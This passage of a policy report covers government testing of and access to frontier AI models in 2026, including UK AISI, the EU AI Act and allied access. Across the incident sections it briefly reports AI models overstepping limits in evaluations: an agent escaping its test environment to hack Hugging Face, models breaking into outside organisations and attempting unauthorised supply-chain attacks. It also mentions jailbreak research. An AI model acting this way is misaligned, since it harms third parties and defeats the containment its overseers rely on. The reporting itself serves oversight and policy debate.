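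The institute needs access to models with their safeguards on, to learn how hard it is to get a forbidden answer out of them, and with the safeguards off, to learn what an attacker could do after getting past them or stealing the model. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests for misuse under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. The institute must also be able to contain the models it tests. In July 2026, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people during one of the institute's cyber evaluations, although AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

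A model tested early may be unfinished, as the institute found with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. If the developer keeps training the model after handing over a copy, an accurate test of that copy can still understate the capabilities of the version customers receive.

In return, developers get free security testing. In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards across many requests. It said the technique worked against the best-defended systems. A developer could pay a security firm for similar work, but government testers can also draw on knowledge of hostile states that a private firm may lack.

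Early testing gives British security bodies a better idea of what new models will be able to do. The institute works with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced models, and the two have studied how the security industry's methods for reporting software flaws might apply to weaknesses in AI safeguards. In July 2026 the institute's engineers used leading models to search their research platform for configuration mistakes, a small example of defensive use that did not need an unreleased model. Early testing also gives the NCSC time to warn hospitals or banks about a new model's abilities, but those organisations do not get access to the model through it.

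### Mythos 5.1 goes only to American organisations

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to approved users. It said that only certain American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to add more partners in the US and abroad. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before the launch. Jones describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before releasing a model. According to the same report, relayed by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, comparable American bodies did get access.

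The institute still had some access to the new generation. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, so anyone in Britain could use it from 1 September with the public safeguards in place. The institute did not get the version with fewer safeguards, or access before launch, when its findings could still have changed the product.

Anthropic did not explain the decision. The model's hacking ability alone does not account for it, because in the same week UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. OpenAI rates that model "Critical" for cyber risk, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Ticong also points out that the institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5, although Washington had restricted that model to selected American organisations too.

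Anthropic had other reasons to be careful. It had paused some outside cyber evaluations in August while it tightened containment and monitoring, and the Commerce Department had reserved the right to bring back export licensing. OpenAI was under no such order. Either reason could have played a part, but nobody involved has said that it did.

The British government reacted mildly in public. Henry de Zoete, who directs the institute, conceded in September that Anthropic had not shared its newest model. But he said, according to Koopman, that relations with all the leading developers were still strong and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. In private, officials reportedly feared that American laboratories were turning protectionist.

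People outside government were blunter. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the episode "just the start of what is to come" and dismissed any British AI strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years. McBride argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology. The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed the episode on Britain's regulation of online speech, though no official has given that as a reason.

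### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. President Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days before the story appeared.

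The American official said Washington wanted its own systems to be secure before developers shared the models with partners. Asked to justify the request, the official said "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model.

If that was already the policy, it is a little surprising that the institute got GPT-6 Astra before its release. This could have happened only if American testers finished with Astra early enough to leave the British some time, or if OpenAI did not follow the policy. It is also unclear from the reports when the request reached Anthropic. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House made the request in September and that it prompted the company to restrict Mythos 5.1. Both can be true only if the request arrived on 1 September, the day of the launch, so an earlier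 request seems more likely.

Reports also differ on how many models the institute missed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. Other accounts name only Mythos 5.1 as withheld. By the time the story broke, the institute could use the three September models as an ordinary customer, though without the special configurations that developers give testers.

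### The October reversal and the models since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary carried by The Straits Times, reports that American developers could again share unreleased models with the institute without getting into trouble with the White House. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher relays the Telegraph's explanation that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately, and its report that the restored access also covered Google DeepMind's models.

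The reversal reportedly lets developers share models but does not require them to. The reports do not mention a published agreement, a minimum testing period or a promise of notice before Washington changes its policy again. They also do not make clear whether American testers still go first.

British ministers still criticise AI companies in public, although Britain depends on American permission. The next day, Narayan argued in a London speech that AI companies could not be left to police themselves (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves*). The planned measures included changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty of companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches, but they would not oblige an American developer to hand over a model.

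TNW suggested in September that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but as of 25 November the institute's blog listed no evaluation of it or of OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

The institute's silence on Mythos 5.2 is weak evidence that it lacked access. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the release but first posted about the model 25 days afterwards, on 28 September. With the same delay, a post on Mythos 5.2 would have come out around 4 December.

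| Model (2026) | What is publicly known of UK AISI's access |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Tested an early checkpoint, then a newer one |
| Fable 5, June | Tested the safeguards in the weeks before release |
| Mythos 5, June | Was testing it by late July |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Not before release; no report of access since |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested before release |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Reportedly withheld before release, though accounts differ |
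| Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 | No published evaluation as of 25 November |

### Going first or testing twice

The American case for going first is reasonable up to a point. A new model may find serious flaws in American government networks, and the government has good reason to want to know about them before anyone else. Officials could also repeat the worry about theft that they raised over Project Glasswing in April. If Britain had its own leading developers, its government might well demand to go first too.

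But it matters a great deal whether Britain has to wait until American officials have tested the model or until American systems are secure. Testing can finish in weeks, but fixing the flaws it finds takes much longer, as the backlog from Project Glasswing shows. If the United States waited until its systems were literally secure, it might never share anything. If it waits only for its own tests to finish, many of the flaws they find will still be unfixed when Britain receives the model, so the delay will improve security less than the official's explanation implies.

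Withholding a model from one allied laboratory also does little to prevent theft from the developer. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

Excluding UK AISI from early testing would remove a second opinion from people who do not answer to the US government. The NSA leads the American assessments and has its own uses for the models. UK AISI publishes many of its results, and much of what other governments know about Mythos Preview's abilities comes from its tests, so excluding it would also leave countries that have never had early access knowing less. After GPT-6 Astra's release, the institute reported that in simulations the model attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A developer or customer might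 want to know that before giving the model a long unsupervised task.

The value of a second test is also limited. RUSI notes that evaluations before release only partly predict how a model will perform in a real operation. A late test does less harm if the model is restricted than if it is public, because only approved users have it in the meantime. This is only partly reassuring for Mythos 5.1, since the public got the same underlying model on the same day.

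The two governments could take turns testing a model during the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 provides before it goes to trusted partners. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 1 November and gives it to American officials on 2 October. If they finish on 18 October, the institute has two weeks, but if they use all 30 days, it has none unless the developer postpones the launch. Britain would therefore need an agreed period of its own. At present it depends on American officials finishing early or a developer being willing to wait.

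Britain regained access, at least on paper, 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. That is between a fifth and a third of the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in July, so this one gap in access probably did only modest harm. The way it happened is more worrying for Britain because, unlike in June, there was no formal order that anyone could challenge in court, and Britain's remedy was a minister's lobbying. A government with less influence in Washington might have waited much longer.

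Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute which relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would let the institute insist on testing public models such as Fable 5.1. It would help much less with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone in Britain. A developer might also have to choose between obeying British law and pleasing the White House, and it could avoid that choice by launching in Britain later.

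## The European Union: legal powers without early access

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 without a legal right to access it. The European Union has a binding law on general-purpose models, the AI Act, but the first confirmation that an EU body was using a Mythos model came on 10 September. By then, Mythos 5 was three months old and American organisations already had its successor, Mythos 5.1.

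The Act was of little help, partly because the Commission could not enforce developers' duties under it until 2 August 2026, 117 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Those duties had applied since August 2025. It was also unclear whether the Act covered a model that Anthropic was not selling in Europe. And the Commission can demand access only to check on a model or its developer, which does not let a European ministry or power company use the model to find flaws in its own systems.

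### Advisers, enforcers and national agencies

European bodies wanted Mythos for different reasons. ENISA, which has no enforcement role, wanted to test the model and use it for defence. The AI Office, as the enforcer, would need a model mainly to judge whether the developer had dealt with the risks. National agencies such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI protect their own governments' networks and advise domestic companies. They work more directly with the computers that need patching, but only the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models.

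Access for ENISA does not automatically extend to the BSI or ANSSI. The Next Web guessed in *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* that limits on sharing findings with member states were one difficulty in the talks, though neither side had disclosed what the difficulties were.

### What the Commission can demand

The Act's strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those about as capable as the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number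 of users. An April analysis by the law firm CMS, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, says there is little doubt that Mythos would qualify.

The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Under the Code, they must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before placing a model on the EU market.

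*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers. The AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, and finally require changes to the model or its withdrawal from the market. *Article 92* (European Commission) allows an evaluation if the documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. Neither ground covers scanning a member state's tax system for flaws.

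For those purposes, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), adopted on 20 July, allows access to the model's weights and source code, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did.

*Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that refuses access (European Commission). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The official text has only the 3% limit, although Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for refusing access or information.

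### A model that nobody sells in Europe

Suppose an American software company uses Mythos in California to find a flaw in its product, and a hospital in Milan later installs the patch. The model has affected a European system even though nobody in Europe has used it.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when the developer places a model on the EU market. Freshfields, another law firm, says this includes offering the model through an online interface or a cloud service, whether or not the customer pays. If Anthropic served only American customers in America, it had done neither in the EU. Its claim to fall outside these duties would have been weaker if a partner's engineers had been using the model from an office in Dublin.

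The Commission reads "placing on the market" more broadly, and says a model can also qualify if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it provides to others. The Commission could argue that Mythos had become essential to software that Europeans buy. But the partners had maintained that software for years without Mythos, and it would be hard to treat their internal work as Anthropic's. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

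The Act also covers some AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and a patch written by Mythos might count as output. CMS considers it unclear whether this rule would cover even a model that was blocked in Europe but used to hack European systems. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) discusses the rule in connection with AI systems and treats general-purpose models separately, so the rule would probably fit a security product built on Mythos better than Mythos itself.

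Anthropic could also have cited the exemption for "research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market. CMS thought this would probably work, which seems a little generous because Glasswing's members were securing real products and Anthropic had already set a price for continued use. Anthropic had a simpler defence, because it had not offered the model in the EU.

Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico in April that this was why the EU had been sidelined, according to The Decoder. heise online's *Anthropic* called the EU authorities "formally powerless". Whatever a court might have decided, they were powerless in practice because the Commission could not yet compel anyone.

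The Commission's case became much stronger in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Commission can argue that Anthropic placed the model underlying both versions on the EU market by selling one of them to Europeans. The same argument applies to Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. It would not work for a model that only the developer's own staff used. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers such a model, and proposes that it should unless the developer built and used the model solely for scientific research.

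### From April's silence to an offer in June

Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in April, and only the BSI had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said the agency was learning how the model worked but could not test it. ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office had held regular technical meetings with Anthropic since August 2025, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. The office did not tell Politico whether they had discussed Mythos.

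The Commission and Anthropic met four or five times after the April announcement without reaching an agreement. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank wanted access too, because Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks use. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the Commission to get the model for ENISA. Anthropic declined to attend a parliamentary hearing, saying the invitation had come at short notice.

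During the same weeks, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new cyber model. IAPP reports that the company wanted Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure to be "properly defended". The offer made Anthropic look uncooperative by comparison. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received Mythos "if needed".

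Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company would let ENISA join Project Glasswing.

### No sign of working access before 12 June

Some accounts then described the offer as if ENISA already had the model. Techzine wrote that Anthropic "is granting" access. After the June directive, Constantin wrote in a report on early Mythos users that the order had cut ENISA off, which suggests that the agency had access before then.

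However, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. An ENISA spokesperson told reporters that Anthropic had offered access but "the conditions are still being agreed", according to The Next Web. A source in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* also described terms for "future access".

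These statements date from the first days of June, so ENISA could have received the model in the week or so before the directive. This is unlikely, because the two sides had been discussing terms for weeks and the Commission did not describe access as restored when it announced it in September. ENISA most likely had no access yet on 12 June and lost only the prospect of it.

It is also unclear which model Anthropic had promised. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) says the company had promised Mythos 5 three months earlier, but Anthropic did not release that model until 9 June. The original offer was more likely for membership of Glasswing, whose members were using Mythos Preview at the time.

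### Mythos 5 arrives in September

On 10 September, 93 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its first partners, Regnier announced that ENISA had access to the model and was testing it. He credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The date ENISA's access began is not public, and ENISA still could not use Mythos 5.1.

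OpenAI seemed much quicker to give ENISA its model, but the agency still got it only after the public did. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. UK AISI had tested it before the release. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA had received, and a version with more safeguards would let the agency do less with it.

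Anthropic was not solely responsible for the summer's delay. ENISA may have needed time to meet Glasswing's security requirements. Access for foreign members also depended on the US government during and after the June directive. Public accounts don't show how much of the delay each factor caused.

Washington also had reasons to be wary. In April, the White House had opposed expanding Glasswing, partly because it feared theft. From its point of view, the AI Act allows a foreign regulator to demand the weights of a model that US agencies treat as a security asset. Trade disputes made agreement harder. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate law on digital markets. The Commission said in June that it was stepping up talks with the United States about powerful new models.

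### Whether to admit the adviser first

Developers have reason to prefer ENISA to the AI Office because the AI Office, as a regulator, could treat a failed safeguard as evidence for a fine. ENISA is not a regulator, and neither is UK AISI, which gives developers the same reason to cooperate with it. ENISA would also probably be satisfied with access to a model hosted by the developer, while the AI Office can ask for the weights.

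The power to switch off logs could worry even a cooperative developer, because a company that suspects theft or a misbehaving model needs records of what the model did. But the Commission has a reason to want privacy, since a developer that could watch the tests might learn how to pass them.

An American developer might also face conflicting orders. If the Commerce Department brought back export licensing while the Commission was demanding the weights, Anthropic could face a fine in Europe for withholding them or penalties in the United States for handing them over.

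But a developer gets limited protection from giving access only to ENISA, the adviser. The Commission negotiated and announced ENISA's access, so the developer should expect any serious finding to reach the AI Office. It can also be fined for refusing the AI Office access. Christoph adds that the Commission has promised more trust to companies that sign the Code of Practice and more questions to those that don't, which gives developers some reason to cooperate early.

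The Decoder attributes Britain's better access mainly to expertise. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in total, but rigid pay and slow procedures had made it hard to hire specialists. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies as enforcement began. Fear of regulation doesn't fully explain the difference. OpenAI is subject to the Act and still dealt with ENISA, which suggests that the Act does not by itself stop a developer from cooperating.

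### The planned investigations

By 26 August the Commission had begun to use its new powers by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

The AI Office then concentrated on two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring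 of how people use models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

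The research exemption could decide these cases. Both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Pistillo notes that the Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, including development before release. That helps the Commission much more if the model later went on sale in Europe than if it never did.

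Under the July regulation, the Commission can ask for a model and evaluate it before opening an investigation, and in urgent cases it can temporarily keep a model off the market. Formal proceedings are a step towards a fine, and a company that receives preliminary findings gets at least 21 days to respond.

### Power and access compared

| Body | Legal power to demand a model | Access to Mythos models |
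|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | Mythos Preview in April; Mythos 5 by late July |
| ENISA | None | Mythos 5, confirmed on 10 September |
| AI Office | Since 2 August, for models the AI Act covers | None reported; information requests only, as of 4 December |
| BSI | None over general-purpose models | Talks without access in April |

ENISA got access 39 days after the Commission's powers took effect, so the threat of using them may have helped. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before that date, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure mattered. Although the powers have clearly produced documents, there is no public evidence that they have secured access to a model.

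The EU's legal powers also did not get ENISA access to Mythos 5.1. In September, ENISA, which was backed by a binding law, and UK AISI, which relied on goodwill, were both waiting for the model, and Anthropic was working with the US government on who could have it next.

A fine could still make a developer take a European request more seriously, especially if the developer has many paying customers in Europe. The Commission's harshest measure, removing a model from the market, would be a poor way to get access. It would punish the developer, but it would also deprive European companies of a tool for defending their systems, while attackers elsewhere could keep using whatever they had.

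## Allies, partners and China: who was offered what

Most governments outside the United States, Britain and the EU institutions first encountered Mythos Preview as a threat to their banks. Finance ministers and central bankers held meetings about it in April 2026, weeks before most of them had any prospect of using it. On 2 June Anthropic admitted organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, but for many of those countries it is unclear whether the government, a company or both got access.

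### Finance ministries and central banks

In Canada, the central bank's financial sector resiliency group discussed Mythos in April, according to Advisor.ca's *AI Minister to meet with Anthropic on cyber risks posed by Mythos*. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, met the company the following week and called its decision to withhold the model from the public "the responsible path".

Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported on 17 April that the Indian payment companies One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked to test the model on their own systems. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told the heads of the country's banks to secure their systems and later compared the threat to that of war. By then India was also negotiating with Anthropic and the US government, according to Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic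 To Get Mythos' Early Access*.

Australia's financial regulators put pressure on the firms they supervise. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees banks, insurers and pension funds, named Mythos in a letter of 30 April and threatened enforcement against firms that failed to control AI risks (Claims Journal, 2026). The letter drew on a review from late 2025, before Mythos, that found some firms relied heavily on a single AI provider and had little planned for losing it. A week later, the corporate regulator told financial firms that their readiness varied widely (Murdoch, 2026, *Australia regulator calls for urgent cybersecurity action to counter Mythos*).

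Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), praised Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos, although the ECB and euro-area finance ministers also wanted access. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that no European bank had the model as of 16 June. British banks didn't have it either, even though UK AISI had been testing it since April. Cyber Daily's *Australian organisations to gain access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had turned them down and that OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5 to nine of them instead, including HSBC and Lloyds.

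The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026) gives the clearest explanation of why banks came first. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, said on 2 June that finance cannot work without cross-border transactions, and that a very large number of them pass instantly between Japan and the United States. The US government therefore has its own reason to want Japanese banks to be secure. Every country also licenses its banks, so governments are used to discussing them with each other. Katayama also argued that most people who would misuse such a model want money, so banks are the most likely targets.

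Another, simpler reason was probably that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been dealing with Mythos since the day of the announcement, and finance ministers already knew how to reach him.

### How Japan got access

Officials from Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, met Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May. The American side indicated that it would look favourably on giving them Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. FStech's headline was *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*, but at that point the banks had only a promise, which Katayama says Bessent expected to keep in about two weeks.

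On 2 June, at a time agreed with Anthropic, Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions had access to Mythos Preview. She would not name the institutions, saying that these were contracts between private companies, "even if the government is taking a leading role". The Japanese government had paid nothing.

Katayama said she did not know when those with access would begin testing. She said that few companies apart from Microsoft or Apple could do all the work in-house, and that outside vendors had to take part because they had written much of the Japanese banks' software.

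Japan had other suppliers besides Anthropic. It already had access to GPT-5.5, and the three banks became eligible for a Google tool while Anthropic's newest models were suspended in June, according to *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool*. If one American company withdraws its model, the banks can turn to another, but a US order covering every developer would cut off their access to all of these models.

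### Governments and companies in the June expansion

Three governments outside the United States, Britain and the EU publicly confirmed in the first days of June that they had access. Solomon said in Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) that Canada had it through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Japan announced its access the same day. Libatique's *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* reports that on 4 June the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government and some private companies.

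It is much harder to find out which companies got access. Capital Brief asked nearly 40 Australian companies and agencies, and none would confirm that they had the model (*Confusion reigns as corporate Australia waits for Mythos*). Canadian banks would not say either, according to TNW's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*. South Korean companies were relatively open. CPO Magazine lists Samsung, SK Telecom, the state's Korea Internet & Security Agency and NATO among the members that confirmed they were joining.

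| Country or body | Government access | Company access |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Confirmed on 4 June; agencies not named | Some companies; none named |
| Canada | Confirmed on 2 June, through its cyber security centre | Not disclosed |
| Japan | Confirmed on 2 June | Some financial institutions; none named |
| South Korea | Its internet security agency, reportedly confirmed | Samsung and SK Telecom, reportedly confirmed; SK Hynix, from one unnamed source |
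| India | Some agencies, according to unnamed sources | Some companies, according to unnamed sources |
| New Zealand | Not specified | Not specified |
| France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | None confirmed | Members reported in each country; none named |
| NATO | Reportedly confirmed, for the organisation itself | Not applicable |
| China | Anthropic refused a request in April | None reported |

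Fewer than ten Indian entities, public and private combined, were given access to Mythos, according to Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Most of India's ministries, state governments and banks must therefore have had no access.

Whether a government or a company gets access affects which systems can be checked and repaired. If only SK Telecom has the model, it can repair its phone network but not the tax office's systems. A bank in Toronto, if only Canada's cyber security centre has the model, depends on what the centre is willing and able to check for it.

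When an alliance or agency gets access to a model, its member states do not automatically get it too. Cyber Daily relayed a report that NATO and "ENISA nations" would have access, but NATO's access does not let the Polish or Turkish government use the model. The Five Eyes partners do not have joint access either. Britain had Mythos Preview in April, while Canada and Australia confirmed access in June.

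Most of these countries first got advance notice, one of the five kinds of access. Anthropic briefed the Reserve Bank of Australia, the Australian Treasury and 170 representatives of organisations that run nationally important systems, such as banks, grocery chains and transport operators. OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes governments on its own cyber model in April. Glasswing then added access for defensive use.

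There is no public evidence that any government in the table tests Anthropic's models before release or uses them against other countries' systems. Such use would be easy to miss, though, because the Australian Signals Directorate and the parent agency of Canada's cyber security centre both collect foreign intelligence as well as defend networks.

Organisations without the model may still receive findings from those that have it. In a speech in late June, APRA told Australian firms with early access that it expected them to share what they learned with competitors and suppliers. Some of the largest banks had already volunteered to help smaller firms.

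The countries that joined on 2 June had waited 56 days since the April announcement, roughly a quarter of the head start if it lasted about seven months. The June directive came ten days later. It did not affect the Preview, which the new members had joined to use, but it changed how their regulators thought about the risk. APRA began to warn of a "sovereign access risk", meaning that a foreign government's decision could disable a bank's defences. It told boards to ask who controls access to a model and what they would do without it.

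### The "trusted partners" idea at Evian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the directive was still in force. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six were "quite annoyed and upset" about the different treatment of foreign users.

Diplomats told Reuters that leaders had discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the most advanced American models despite the ban. The partners would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

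It is unclear who proposed this. Several delegations raised it with the Americans around the opening dinner, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who had signed the directive four days before the diplomats spoke to Reuters. These approaches suggest that the idea came from the countries that had lost access. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes it as a compromise, neither a purely French idea nor an American concession, under which partners would accept conditions on use and oversight. The G7 published no such conditions, so they may be only a reasonable guess at what Washington would have asked for.

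President Emmanuel Macron of France appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that somebody could shut it off at any moment. On 17 June he predicted progress in the coming weeks. In a joint statement that day, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to study the effects of advanced AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs, but they did not promise access.

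RUSI writes that European leaders did not discuss the directive when they met Trump and the laboratories, and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. This may be consistent with the Reuters report, whose sources described conversations on the margins of the summit.

The scheme lost its immediate purpose on 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls it was meant to grant exemptions from. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back had all been American. International members of Glasswing had to wait for Anthropic's talks with the US government, and the G7 had given them no list, criteria or deadline to cite in those talks. The "trusted partners" of Executive Order 14409 belong to a separate American arrangement.

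### What Washington wanted from allies in July

Ending the directive did not restore the allies' confidence. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, published just after the controls ended, describes an administration that judged allies by how much they helped the United States win the AI race and no longer considered shared values and security interests enough. Trump told Axios that America was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way in business.

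Washington still wanted the allies' help with other parts of the AI industry. In late June, while waiting for access to Mythos, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and other materials for AI. The European Commission said on 1 July that it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime and hoped to step up its talks with Anthropic, but that its laws were "not up for negotiation".

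Omran Sharaf, who is responsible for science and technology at the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should help set controls, so that everyone applies similar standards without having them "imposed".

An ally could therefore contribute to the American supply chain without gaining a right to use the models built with it. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were concluding they should work with the American system where possible and build alternatives to the rest.

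### The refusal to China

At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank reportedly asked Anthropic to give China access to Mythos. Anthropic refused. The New York Times, which reported the exchange on 12 May, wrote that US officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it did not know of any such request and denied that the government was involved.

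Outsiders cannot settle this. The officials have not published their evidence, and the embassy would have had good reason to deny an official request that had failed. Governments use scholars to raise awkward subjects because a refusal is then less embarrassing, but scholars also sometimes ask for things on their own.

The answer would probably have been no in either case, because Anthropic could not have helped China defend itself without also giving it ways to attack others. China runs much of the same software as everyone else, so it has a real defensive use for Mythos. But a flaw that Chinese engineers found in Linux would also exist on American servers until somebody reported and patched it, and maintainers were already far behind.

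Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reports that Chinese officials increasingly feared somebody would use Mythos against China. An August post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, said the American idea of "control" meant making China accept an order partly written by American companies.

Among the countries that lacked access, only China produces such models itself. Its developers released GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro within months, so the refusal only delayed China's access to this level of ability.

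### Countries in neither camp

The reported list of 14 countries is incomplete, but it includes none in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia or the Middle East. Anthropic said in June that it intended to extend Glasswing much further geographically. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing included about 200 organisations at the time, at most one for every thousand in that estimate.

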